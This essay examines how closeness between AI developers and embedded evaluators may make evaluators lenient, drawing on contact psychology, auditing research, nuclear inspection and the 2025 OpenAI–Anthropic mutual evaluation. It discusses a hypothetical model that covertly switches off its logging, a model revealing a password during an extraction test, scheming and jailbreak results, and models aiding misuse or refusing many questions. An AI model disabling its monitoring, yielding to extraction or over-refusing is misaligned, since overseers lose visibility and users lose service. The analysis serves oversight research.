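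The league as a whole still narrowed the divisions between castes, because having teammates from other castes helped more than having opponents from them hurt. A working relationship can therefore include some opposition and still improve. Lowe's result is a warning mainly for companies whose testers and developers meet only as opponents, for example in a meeting where an evaluator defends the grade "significant".

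Testing has winners and losers only if the teams are rewarded that way. Suppose a company rewards its red team for the number of failures it finds and its developers for releasing on time. Each hidden shutdown the red team finds then counts in its favor and against the developers. If managers instead hold both teams responsible for failures that customers discover after release, finding the shutdowns early helps both. The red team attacks the model the same way under either scheme. Shared responsibility works less well with external evaluators, because their pay shouldn't depend on the developer's success, but they and the developer can still both be praised for finding and understanding a failure in time.

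Lowe's finding on favouritism also gives reason to doubt that friendship always corrupts judgement. Players with teammates from other castes came to favour their own caste less. A tester who had assumed bad faith might likewise become fairer after working with the developers, though one who was already fair could become lenient. The experiment can't show at what point fairness would give way to leniency, because the only bias it examined was favouritism towards one's own caste.

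### The cost of harmony

Saguy, Tausch and colleagues (2009), in *The Irony of Harmony*, studied how friendly contact affects the weaker side. They randomly assigned students to two groups and gave one group the power to divide course credits between the two. Before that group divided the credits, members of both groups met and talked, some about what the groups had in common and others about how they differed.

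Students in the weaker group who had talked about common ground expected fairer treatment from the powerful group than those who had talked about differences did. But the powerful group kept the larger share after either kind of conversation.

In a second study, Saguy and colleagues surveyed Arabs in Israel. Those with more positive contact with Jews saw Jews as fairer, and people who saw Jews as fairer were less supportive of social change. *Intergroup Contact and Attitudes Toward the Principle and Practice of Racial Equality* (Dixon, Durrheim and Tredoux, 2007) found a similar pattern in a telephone survey of 1,917 South Africans. Black respondents with better contact with White people were less supportive of policies to redress racial inequality, but White respondents with better contact with Black people were more supportive.

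Surveys can't establish that contact caused these views. Later surveys of disadvantaged groups also found that the link was weak on average and, in a sizeable minority of them, reversed. The experiment on course credits is better evidence of cause, but it involved students who had just met.

Like the weaker group in the experiment, an external evaluator depends on the other side to divide up something it needs. After several friendly months, the evaluator might not insist on a written right to publish, because the people it deals with seem unlikely to block anything. Those people may be sincere and still have no say when the company's lawyers or executives read the draft. In the experiment, the students who chatted also divided the credits, but at a developer the friendly engineer is often not the person with the veto. The engineer's friendliness is then an even poorer guide to whether the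 developer will block publication.

Public promises can raise expectations, just as friendly conversation can. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, and that the agreements the company signed with four assessors in November fell short of this. Mowshowitz still welcomed the agreements, but an evaluator that had turned down other work because of the pledge would have had reason to be less pleased.

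The comparison with evaluators has limits, though. The weaker groups in this research stopped pressing to be treated better, whereas an evaluator's main job is to criticise a model. An evaluator could be too trusting about its contract and still write a severe report. Unlike a group of students, it also has lawyers, a reputation and usually other clients or donors. Too much trust is most dangerous where the terms of access determine the findings, because an evaluator that trusts a developer to volunteer anything relevant may never ask for the training logs that would have shown the shutdowns starting months earlier.

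The pattern in South Africa suggests that developers who know evaluators well may become more willing to grant them rights, while the evaluators become less inclined to demand them. If so, evaluators would do best to agree on terms for access, publication and disputes before they become friends with developers, or to have someone who stays outside the company negotiate those terms.

### Merging the groups or keeping them apart

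Researchers who accept that contact between groups can reduce hostility still disagree about whether people should forget which group they belong to. Dovidio, Gaertner and Kawakami (2003) review the main answers in *Intergroup Contact*.

Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio proposed that bias falls when members of two groups come to see themselves as one group. With two colleagues, they tested this in *Reducing Intergroup Bias* (1989). They had people form groups of three, then brought two groups together and used seating, names and other cues to make the six people feel like one group, two groups or separate individuals. People who felt like one group or like individuals showed less bias than people who felt like two groups, but for different reasons, which matters for testers. Those who felt like one group came to like the former outsiders more, while those who felt like individuals came to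 like their former groupmates less.

A common identity therefore leads people to favour outsiders as they favour their own group. This could be useful for developers, since people take criticism better from an insider, but it is risky for testers. Financial auditors who identify with a client tend to accept the client's position more readily, and an evaluator who thinks of a lab's staff as "us" might do the same.

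Strong identification doesn't always silence people, however. Dominic Packer and Alison Chasteen (2010), in *Loyal Deviance*, found that strongly identified group members were more willing to disagree with a group norm when they thought about how it harmed the group. An employee on an internal red team may report the nine shutdowns because they love the company and fear what the model could do to it. The same employee has less reason to report a failure that would hurt the public but not the company.

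Gaertner and Dovidio also developed a second option, the dual identity, in which people keep their own group identity while feeling part of a larger group. In their team's survey of a multiethnic American high school, students who identified both as American and as members of a minority showed less bias than those who identified only with the minority. But in their research on stepfamilies and merged companies, a stronger sense of being two groups within one went with worse relations. This may be because people wanted different things in each setting. Managers who merge two banks want a single bank, so they see lasting loyalty to the old banks as a failure, while Korean American students aren't expected to stop being Korean. The high school is the better comparison for evaluators and developers, who are supposed to remain separate. However, a company that calls its evaluators "part of the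 family" may come to treat their separateness as disloyalty.

Demis Glasford and John Dovidio's *E Pluribus Unum* (2011) has the result most relevant to adverse findings. Members of minorities who thought about a dual identity were more motivated to seek social change, and more willing to have contact with the majority, than those who thought only about the common identity. Wanting social change isn't the same as reporting a defect in a model, but the experiment suggests that people can want to work with a more powerful group without giving up their complaints against it.

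Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel described a weakness of dual identity in 1999. Members of each group tend to assume that their own habits are the right standard for the larger group. Developers and evaluators may both feel part of "AI safety", but developers may think that being responsible means releasing a model with good safeguards, while evaluators may think it means delaying release until the safeguards have passed every test. Each side can then see the other as a bad member of the community they share, which may hurt more than disagreement with a stranger.

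Miles Hewstone and Rupert Brown took a third position in 1986, that people should stay aware of their separate groups during contact and bring different skills to a joint task. If an engineer forgets that a pleasant colleague is an evaluator, liking the colleague won't improve the engineer's view of evaluators. When Brown and Gillian Wade (1987) had pairs of teams produce a magazine article together, the teams felt friendlier towards each other when each had its own part than when the division of labour was unclear. Clear roles also reduce the rivalry over status that testers and developers are prone to, because they no longer compete to be best at the same thing.

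Visible differences can also make people anxious, and people can generalize a bad experience with one member to the whole group as easily as a good one. In a later lecture to the British Academy, Hewstone distinguished "meaningful contact" from mere mixing and described people overcoming their initial anxiety through good experiences. Developers have no time to overcome that anxiety if an evaluator visits only once, to present bad news.

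The designs would differ roughly as follows if applied to the nine shutdowns. These predictions are inferred from the research above, since nobody appears to have compared the designs in an AI company.

| Design | How developers might receive the finding | How the tester might report it |
|---|---|---|
| One merged group | As advice from a colleague | Informally, over lunch, with no written grade unless someone asks |
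| Distinct roles within a shared identity | As criticism from someone with the same aims | In writing, with a grade the tester chose alone |
| Distinct groups on a joint task | As an outsider's professional verdict, which they may resent | In writing, with a grade the tester chose alone and little worry about seeming disloyal |

Merging engineers and testers into one group leaves the least room for adverse findings. It works well while they are figuring out what happened, but it is dangerous when someone has to grade the result. The choice between the other two arrangements depends on what the larger identity is. If it is the company, testers who share it are expected to be loyal to the organisation under review. If it is a wider group, such as everyone responsible for preventing harm from the model, an adverse report can count as loyal behaviour. Even then, a sense of shared purpose can't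 protect a finding that the developer has the power to suppress, and people whose job is to work with both sides may feel the conflict between them more strongly than anyone else.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, two direct competitors, tried something close to Hewstone and Brown's design. They ran safety tests on each other's models, and on August 27 both published a report called *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*. The companies kept their teams separate, and each used its own methods and wrote its own conclusions.

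According to OpenAI (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic both relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface, using its existing tests with minimal adjustments, and reported the results alongside those of four of its own models. Both companies' reports covered behaviour in deliberately difficult settings and did not estimate how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use.

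| What OpenAI tested | What it published about Anthropic's models |
|---|---|
| Obeying the system's instructions when a user's requests conflict with them | The best results of any model tested, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's trained safeguards | Weaker than o3 and o4-mini, though level with o3 in one scenario after correction for grading errors |
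| Hallucination, or stating false things as fact | Refused up to 70% of questions, and accuracy was low on those they did answer |
| Scheming, or covertly pursuing an aim of its own | Sonnet 4 was among the two best; Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on than off |

OpenAI also published an exchange in which Opus 4 recognised an attempt to extract a password, explained that it should not fall for it, and then revealed the password. It reported that its automatic grader had made mistakes that counted against Claude, and cautioned that Claude had an advantage because red-teamers had written some of the prompts to defeat OpenAI's own models. OpenAI could have left out the grader's mistakes if it only wanted to embarrass a rival, or the caution about the prompts if it only wanted to be polite.

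Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for sabotage, self-preservation, flattery and willingness to help with misuse, and published its report on its *Alignment Science Blog*. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models appeared seriously misaligned, and o3 behaved most robustly. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse, and gave detailed help with drug synthesis and biological weapons in the simulated scenarios. Claude was more cautious, though it too regularly flattered users and sometimes confirmed their delusions. Anthropic thus published serious criticism of OpenAI but also ranked one of OpenAI's models at least level with its own. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* quotes Anthropic's researchers as writing that the science of such evaluations was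 "new and far from mature".

The exercise met Allport's conditions better than most outside evaluations do. The companies had roughly equal status and the same leverage over each other, and both managements supported the work. They met the condition of cooperation less fully, since they mostly tested in parallel. The outcome shows that competitors can exchange access and still publish adverse findings about each other.

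Several things made those findings easy to accept, however. All the models were already on sale, so no release depended on the results. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier in August and could answer several of Anthropic's criticisms by pointing to improvements in the new model. OpenAI also wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic had found generally matched its own research priorities. That may be true, but it would also be a comfortable response to almost any criticism. Mutual testing can also encourage restraint, because each company knows the other is writing a report about it. Readers can't tell whether either company left something out for that reason.

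No one measured whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff trusted each other more after the tests. OpenAI thanked Anthropic's researchers and called for labs to keep holding each other accountable. Yet according to Briefly's digest of the Techzine article, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use. Both companies treated the dispute as separate from the research. If it was separate, the case resembles Mousa's result, in which good relations inside the league changed little outside it.

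A second round nearly happened in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* revealed the talks in September. According to Wallstreetcn's summary of that report, the agreement would have been legally binding and would have given each company access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones. Each would have promised not to keep the other's data. Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026) relays an account that the companies reached the contract stage and then dropped the deal "for unknown reasons".

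Ehsan, who writes for an investment site, suggests two motives. A rival could use its access to copy a model's abilities, and a company that released a model after a documented warning would face greater liability if the model did harm. This is speculation, but both motives come from the companies' interests and would remain even if their researchers liked each other more. Better testing would even increase the fear of liability, since a precise warning does a company more damage in court than a vague one.

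## How does closeness make an auditor lenient?

Financial auditors have long worked in the position that embedded AI evaluators are now entering. They rely, often for years, on a client's staff to explain the books, and then tell investors whether the accounts follow the rules. The client pays them and can replace them. If closeness makes evaluators lenient, the effect should be easier to see in auditing than in a field as young as AI evaluation.

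### From familiarity to a lenient grade

The usual explanation is that an auditor becomes lenient through small steps, none of which requires anyone to lie. Suppose the evaluator who finds the nine hidden shutdowns has worked beside the developers for a year, shares their jargon and says "we" when talking about the model. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that any relationship that builds a common identity like this between auditor and client makes the auditor less independent, and they cite several studies in which audit decisions got worse as the relationship lengthened.

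The developers then say that the logging program kept crashing during training, so the model learned to switch it off. The evaluator is now judging their explanation instead of working one out from the transcripts. Auditors are usually in the same position, because the client prepares the accounts and the auditor only has to say whether they comply with the rules. In experiments cited by Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, people were more willing to approve somebody else's biased proposal than to make one themselves.

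In two of the nine transcripts, the logging program crashes just before the model switches it off, and in the other seven it doesn't. An evaluator who hopes the developers are right may treat the two as confirmation, look for reasons to discount the seven, such as crashes that went unrecorded, and then grade the failure as minor. People generally examine unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence, and they tend not to notice.

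The auditor then has to defend that grade. If the next model switches off its log in 20 of 200 runs, calling this significant would raise the question of why nine was minor. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues describe an auditor who accepts a practice at the edge of the rules in one year and then, to justify that decision, accepts something just beyond the edge in the next. In the third year the auditor endorses a clear violation, and by the fourth is helping the client hide it. They offer this sequence as a hypothesis about how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, not as a record of what Andersen's auditors did each year.

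### Bias without dishonesty

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues call this process moral seduction. They think deliberate corruption is the exception and most professionals never notice the pressures that slant their conclusions. In hearings in 2000, members of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, looked for a memo or email proving that an auditor had knowingly bent an audit. Auditors who are unaware of their bias have nothing incriminating to write down. Lobbyists for the accounting firms argued that nobody had shown a single audit to be tainted by the consulting work that auditors sold to the same clients. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues compared this argument to demanding proof that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer.

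This argument is plausible but convenient, since a missing memo is equally consistent with auditors who aren't biased. Some auditors also did conspire. Regulators found that Andersen had helped Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company, hide its true accounts. The accounting researcher Mark Nelson wanted more data before any reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform, and that the industry had used arguments like Nelson's to protect itself.

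Three of the four also ran experiments on the question. For *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), they recruited 139 auditors at one of the four largest American audit firms and gave them five cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half the auditors were told that the company in question had hired them, and the other half were told that they were working for an outside investor. Those told the company had hired them approved its accounting in 29% of cases and the others in 21%, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations.

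These auditors had reason to watch for bias in their own judgments. They had all recently come from Andersen, which had just shut down after a criminal conviction, and they had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias". But the study had no neutral group, so some of the gap may come from auditors being unusually strict on behalf of an investor.

In the same experiment, some of the auditors worked out the right accounting for themselves before judging the company's version. This made no significant difference, which casts doubt on the idea that starting with the client's account contributes to the bias. An evaluator who writes down a grade before hearing from the developers may still benefit, for example by having a record of what changed afterwards, but this result gives little reason to expect a less biased grade.

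Two further experiments tested whether people can set a bias aside when they are paid to. Members of the public played the buyer and seller of a fictional company, each with an adviser. After giving their advice, the advisers estimated the company's true value, and their clients never saw these estimates. The advisers earned a bonus if they came close to the valuation of a panel of accounting and finance professors.

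| Millions of dollars | Buyer's advisers | Seller's advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Professors' valuation | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Advisers' private valuation, first of the two experiments | 9.8 | 17.6 |
| How far they thought their role had moved them | 0.1 down | 0.9 up |
| Advisers' private valuation, second of the two experiments | 11.3 | 16.5 |
| How far they thought their role had moved them | 0.6 down | 1.1 up |

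The advisers knew that their role had influenced them, but they greatly underestimated how much. This is the best evidence that the bias is unconscious, because people who were only pretending to believe their client would have stopped pretending to win the bonus. Its weakness is that the advisers had just been helping one side of a negotiation, which auditors and AI evaluators aren't supposed to do. The bias among the professional auditors is therefore a better guide to how biased auditors and evaluators are likely to be.

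### Auditors who say "we"

None of these experiments measured identification. Survey researchers measure it by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". They then compare the answers with the same people's judgements.

Bamber and Iyer (2007) surveyed 252 practising auditors for *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*. Those who identified more with a client were more likely to give in to the client's preferred position. More experienced auditors and those who identified strongly with their profession were less likely to give in.

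Swedish researchers have found much the same. In *Auditors' identification with their clients*, Svanberg and Öhman (2015) surveyed 141 auditors outside the largest firms and linked identifying with clients to giving in to them and to a wider range of acts that lower audit quality. In *Client-identified auditor's initial negotiation tactics*, 152 experienced audit partners imagined a dispute with their largest client. The more they identified with their clients, the more likely they were to start the negotiation by conceding or compromising.

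The closest parallel to AI evaluation may be a survey of government supervisors, who don't depend on the firms they watch for repeat business. In *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, Veltrop and de Haan (2014) surveyed 254 people at the two Dutch agencies that supervise banks, insurers and financial markets. The supervisors had previously worked in the financial sector for an average of 4.9 years. Those who had worked there longer tended to identify with it more, though the correlation was only 0.17. Supervisors who identified more with the sector also tended to perform worse at work (standardised coefficient −0.17). A supervisor who identified one standard deviation more than a colleague scored about 0.12 points lower on a seven-point performance scale.

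Even that small effect is less certain than it looks. The unadjusted correlation between identification and performance was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The larger figure appears only after the researchers adjust for other differences, including how strongly supervisors identified with their own profession. The performance scores are also a poor measure of leniency. Because the survey was anonymous, supervisors rated themselves as they thought their boss would, on items such as whether they adequately completed their duties. A lenient supervisor with a lenient boss could score very well.

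The survey offers only mixed evidence that contact builds identification. In the main analysis, supervisors with more years at the agency identified slightly more with the sector (coefficient 0.14), but Veltrop and de Haan write in their discussion that agency tenure had no effect. The survey did not follow the same supervisors over time, so the pattern may only mean that people who like bankers stay longer in jobs that involve meeting them.

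### Admiration and acquaintance

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014), the legal scholar James Kwak offers a broader explanation of why American regulators so often took the banks' side before 2008, even where nobody had bribed them and the public interest was open to dispute. His theory of cultural capture is that regulators are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, or people in their social circle.

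Kwak illustrates identity with an incident from 2010. Officials setting up a new consumer protection agency were visiting a large financial company, and one of its executives introduced himself to someone he thought was one of the officials. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied. The person worked for the company's main regulator, which kept staff on the premises.

For status, he relies on experiments. In one, researchers declared some participants "stars" after a trivia quiz, although they had chosen them more or less at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. People also copy those of higher status, especially on questions that are hard to work out for themselves. An evaluator who doubts the developers' explanation of a strange result might therefore accept it anyway, knowing that they trained the model and earn several times as much.

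Social ties are a separate cause of leniency. A regulator may feel no kinship with banks and no awe of them, but still prefer not to accuse someone whose children attend the same school. An evaluator who identifies strongly with other evaluators could still find it hard to accuse a former colleague who now works at the lab.

In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak gives an example from the SEC's investigation of Goldman Sachs. James Kidney, a lawyer at the agency, wanted to pursue the bank's senior executives as well, and warned his colleagues against adopting "the thinking of those sponsoring these structures". The head of the team argued for restraint in an email that described defendants in such cases as "good people who have done one bad thing". Kwak calls the email a smoking gun, but concedes that the SEC might have lost the larger case anyway. The email shows that an official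 sympathized with the people under investigation, but not whether a less sympathetic official would have decided differently.

He concedes that there are always several possible explanations for why a person holds a belief, and that experiments on real regulatory decisions would be impractical. He also counts identity, status and acquaintance as routes to the same outcome, so almost any lenient decision in a small professional world will fit at least one of them. The theory is therefore more useful as a list of things to look for than as a diagnosis of a particular case. Most of those things are present in AI evaluation, where the subject is technically difficult, the labs are famous, and evaluators often share friends and training with the people they assess.

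### Money, knowledge or loyalty?

Auditors who are close to a client usually also depend on its money, so surveys of working auditors can't easily separate the effects of the two. Auditors may identify most with the clients whose fees their careers depend on.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested whether advisers' bias depends on how they are paid. In their first experiment with buyers and sellers, some advisers received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped for a payment that their client could choose to award afterwards. The type of pay changed what advisers told their clients in public, but it had no significant effect on their private valuations. Even advisers on the fixed fee, who gained nothing by favouring anyone, were biased, so the bias doesn't require a financial incentive. The experiment doesn't show that money is harmless, though. It had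 only 56 advisers across six conditions, and clients could award at most $10, so it could not have detected the effect that losing a major client might have on private beliefs.

The next experiment kept pay fixed and varied how well advisers knew their clients. Some never met their clients, some sat beside them and only exchanged paperwork, and some spent a few minutes talking with them about their home towns and hobbies. Chatting made no significant difference. Advisers who never met their clients departed from the professors' valuation by $1.4 million in their client's favour, compared with $3.5 million for the others, but a gap of that size could easily be chance. Working for one side was apparently enough to bias people, even without friendship. A few minutes of small talk creates much less closeness than a year in the same office, so the experiment did not test the effect of long contact.

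Auditors who identify with a client may also agree with it more because they know it better, and this is harder to rule out. Bamber and Iyer point out that auditors have to be familiar with a client to plan a good audit. An evaluator who has spent a year with the developers may accept their explanation of the shutdowns because it is right, while a newcomer wouldn't understand it. If a survey question has no correct answer, the responses don't show whether these auditors are biased or better informed.

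Tim Bauer's *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience* (2015) tested auditors who had no history with the client, and so no chance to learn about it over the years. Auditors who identified more strongly with the client, because they shared its values, still agreed more with the accounting it preferred. An AI evaluator could therefore be lenient towards a lab from the first day, for instance because they share its stated mission of making AI safe.

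The effect may also depend on how much judgement the task requires. In an earlier thesis, *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience*, Bauer found that identification mattered on an ambiguous task but got inconclusive results on an unambiguous one. If the same holds for AI testing, loyalty is more likely to affect whether an evaluator calls nine runs "significant" than whether they count them correctly.

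Liking a client or wanting it to do well may not make an auditor lenient. In *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting*, Herda and Lavelle found that identification, a feeling of being one with the client, reduced auditors' objectivity, while commitment to the client increased it. This fits the finding that loyal members of a group sometimes dissent because they see a norm harming the group.

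Clients can also influence auditors without winning their loyalty. Neidermeyer and two co-authors (2017) surveyed 198 auditors in Sweden about whether their clients' managers showed transformational leadership, a style in which leaders inspire people with a vision. Auditors of such clients were less objective, and their identification with the client explained only part of the link. Many AI labs have leaders with a vision, so a lab could keep its evaluators clearly separate from its staff and still make them less objective.

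### What a profession adds

In Bauer's 2015 experiments, identifying with a client no longer made auditors agree with it more once he had reminded them of their professional identity. The reminder also made them more sceptical. He suggests such reminders as a cheaper alternative to replacing auditors regularly, since the reminders could work from the start of a relationship.

The Dutch survey supports this. Identifying with the financial sector was associated with worse performance among supervisors who identified weakly with their profession (a coefficient of about −0.37 at one standard deviation below average), but hardly at all among those who identified strongly with it (about −0.03 at one standard deviation above). Veltrop and de Haan think that the two identities compete, yet supervisors who identified more with their profession also tended to identify more with the financial sector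 (a correlation of 0.40). Evidently people can feel close to an industry without deferring to it, provided that they feel at least as close to the profession that supervises it.

A strong professional identity may do little if it isn't on a person's mind. In his thesis, Bauer found no sign that auditors with stronger professional identities agreed less with the client, even after a reminder of that identity. But the reminder itself cancelled the pull of the client. The finding on identity strength is in tension with Bamber and Iyer's survey, where auditors who identified more strongly with their profession did resist more. It is also unclear how long a reminder's effect lasts. An evaluator who reads a code of conduct on Monday may have forgotten it by Thursday, when a friendly engineer asks for softer wording.

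Internal red teams belong to the organisation they criticise, so their nearest counterparts are internal auditors. Stefaniak, Houston and Cornell (2012), in *The effects of employer and client identification*, treat internal auditors' attachment to their employer and external auditors' attachment to their client as separate influences on how they evaluate weaknesses in controls, the checks a company uses to prevent errors and fraud. Burt and Libby (2021), in *Organizational identity, professional identity salience and internal auditors' assessments*, predicted that reminding internal auditors of their profession would lead those who identified strongly with their employer to rate such weaknesses as more severe, and their laboratory experiment supported this. A company might therefore get more candid severity grades from its red team by encouraging members to see themselves as part of a wider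 profession.

Professional identity probably helps because it gives auditors another group to be loyal to. An auditor who refuses a client's request disappoints the people they work beside but does what other auditors expect. *Auditor's Dilemma*, from the business school at Queen's University in Canada, reports that auditors who felt more affinity for a client proposed smaller corrections to its accounts, and that explicit pressure made the corrections smaller still. But when the pressure was intense enough to threaten their self-image as independent professionals, they pushed back. A developer who shouts at an evaluator may therefore do less damage than a charming one, because charm doesn't remind the evaluator of their professional duties.

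AI evaluators have much less of a profession to identify with. Accountants have to qualify, and they work to detailed standards. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets rules for auditing public companies, inspects the firms that do it and can punish those that break the rules. Nobody needs a comparable licence to evaluate a frontier model, and no professional body can bar someone for doing it badly. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 laws, company policies and other AI governance frameworks and found that most gave little guidance on how to report an evaluation rigorously. An accountant can look up much of what a good auditor would do, but an evaluator with nine hidden shutdowns and a persuasive developer has to decide almost alone.

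It's unclear which profession a reminder would bring to mind. Many evaluators are machine learning researchers, like the developers, so reminding both groups of their shared profession might draw them closer together.

Accountancy also shows the limits of professional institutions. Andersen had an internal Professional Standards Group to hold its auditors to the highest standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues want legal protection for such groups. They also cite research in which people reasoned more self-critically when they had to justify themselves to experts they respected and whose opinions they couldn't guess. An auditor can easily guess a developer's opinion of an adverse finding, so a reviewer from another evaluator would be a better audience, if the confidentiality rules allowed one.

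### The evaluators' own rules

Some evaluators have published their own conflict-of-interest rules. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose any that remain in the reports they affect. It bans donations from employees of frontier AI companies, as well as donations made at their direction, for example by a foundation. METR does take government money, including support from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office.

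Apollo Research chose nearly the opposite policy on fees. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, following the practice of larger and older industries. It refuses any payment that depends on the result, and any grant or investment from a company it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a company takes no part in evaluating it. Apollo also turns down work that would misrepresent its results.

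Both sets of rules remove obvious temptations, but the experiments suggest that a fair fee won't make an evaluator impartial. The advisers on a fixed fee, the kind of payment Apollo accepts, still leaned towards their clients. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman attributed this more to whom the advisers answered to than to what they earned. On that reasoning, METR has an advantage because the company under review isn't its customer. But METR still relies on the company for access and free use of models, which developers can withdraw as easily as a fee.

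Rules also help readers only if evaluators disclose how the rules applied. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and early 2025, for what they disclosed about how the evaluators were chosen and paid. The average score was 0.15 out of 2. Seventeen reports scored zero, including all three from METR and the one from Apollo, which published its rules only later. Because the scores measure only disclosure, a report by an independent team could also score zero. Only three of the 20 reports gave any information about the evaluators' backgrounds, which might reveal that someone used to work for the developer.

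It is harder to write rules about loyalty than about financial interests. Apollo's recusal rule would exclude an evaluator who owns shares in a lab, but not one whose closest friend trained the model. METR's general disclosure about its staff's social ties is useful, but a reader of the report on the nine shutdowns would learn more from knowing whether the person who graded the shutdowns had such ties.

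## What happened when other industries placed inspectors on site?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every frontier developer to host a standing team of embedded evaluators. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.

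Bank supervisors can give a bank orders as well as inspect it. In 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in bank regulation and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, says they can tell a bank to drop a line of business, stop growing or replace its managers, and in extreme cases can close it. The evaluators Amodei proposed can investigate and report, but have no legal power to stop a company from training or releasing a model. Hill thinks such evaluators are close to an internal compliance department if the company picks them, controls what they see and can ignore them.

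The comparison holds only if findings have consequences the company doesn't control, the evaluator works for an employer the company can't pressure, and someone checks the evaluator. Legal power alone isn't enough, since Hill concedes that bank supervisors have failed to prevent large collapses and have often been accused of being too close to the banks.

### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has stationed inspectors at them since the late 1970s, usually at least two to a site. These resident inspectors walk through the plant, watch the control room, observe safety tests and read the problems workers have logged in the owner's internal reporting system. Federal regulations require the owner to give them free office space and immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", which is close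 to what Anthropic has promised METR. Plant staff are not allowed to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

A resident inspector can't shut down a reactor alone. Residents report to a manager at one of the NRC's regional offices, and the agency decides what to do with a finding. It grades findings by colour, from green for very low safety significance through white and yellow to red. If the first assessment is above green, a panel of NRC officials reviews it, and the owner can argue its case before the grade becomes final. The NRC can then fine the owner or order a shutdown. In 1987 it ordered a shutdown at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where control room operators had been sleeping on duty. Under a similar procedure, developers could blame the nine hidden shutdowns on an unreliable logging program, but people who didn't sit beside them every day would decide whether to lower the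 grade.

The NRC has long limited resident inspectors to seven years at one site. Inspectors, their spouses and their young children can't own shares in companies that run reactors. Federal ethics rules generally keep officials off cases involving a company that employed them in the past year. The agency also warns resident inspectors against close social ties with plant staff. This warning is harder to follow than the ban on shares, because many plants are near small towns where the inspector and the shift manager may be neighbours.

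In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to help control the reaction, had leaked out and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel liner about a third of an inch thick still held back the water, which was at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant.

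An NRC task force that reported in September 2002 found many earlier signs. Boric acid had built up on the lid, and particles of rust and acid had clogged the radiation monitors' filters so badly that workers were changing them every other day instead of once a month. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, concluded in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known of several such signs but had not recognised what they meant. The inspectors had little training in this kind of corrosion, and the NRC considered Davis-Besse a well-run plant. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had also given the NRC incomplete and inaccurate information about the lid.

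This was mainly a failure of knowledge and attention. An inspector with no friends at the plant could have overlooked the same filters. An AI evaluator would make a similar mistake if they read in the developer's bug tracker that the logging program keeps stopping and dismissed it as a nuisance.

The best evidence of leniency concerns NRC headquarters. In autumn 2001, after cracks turned up in similar parts of other plants' reactors, NRC staff drafted an order that would have made Davis-Besse shut down for inspection by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its planned refuelling at the end of March, and the NRC accepted 16 February. In December 2002, the agency's inspector general concluded that the decision was driven largely by a desire to reduce FirstEnergy's costs, and that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. The NRC's chairman,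 Richard Meserve, disputed this. If the inspector general was right, the officials who went easy on the company worked in Maryland, not at Davis-Besse, so shortening the resident inspectors' postings would not have changed their decision.

The NRC used strong powers once the damage was known. It graded the failure red, kept the reactor shut for two years and fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million. The company later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the agency, and agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. Juries convicted two men who had worked on the plant's reports. A developer that misled a private evaluator about its logging program might break a contract, but it wouldn't automatically commit a crime.

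We can't judge from one bad case whether resident inspectors usually help, because their failures are documented more thoroughly than their successes. Several reviews examined how the residents missed the hole at Davis-Besse, but when a resident gets a faulty valve repaired, the only record is a few lines in a quarterly report.

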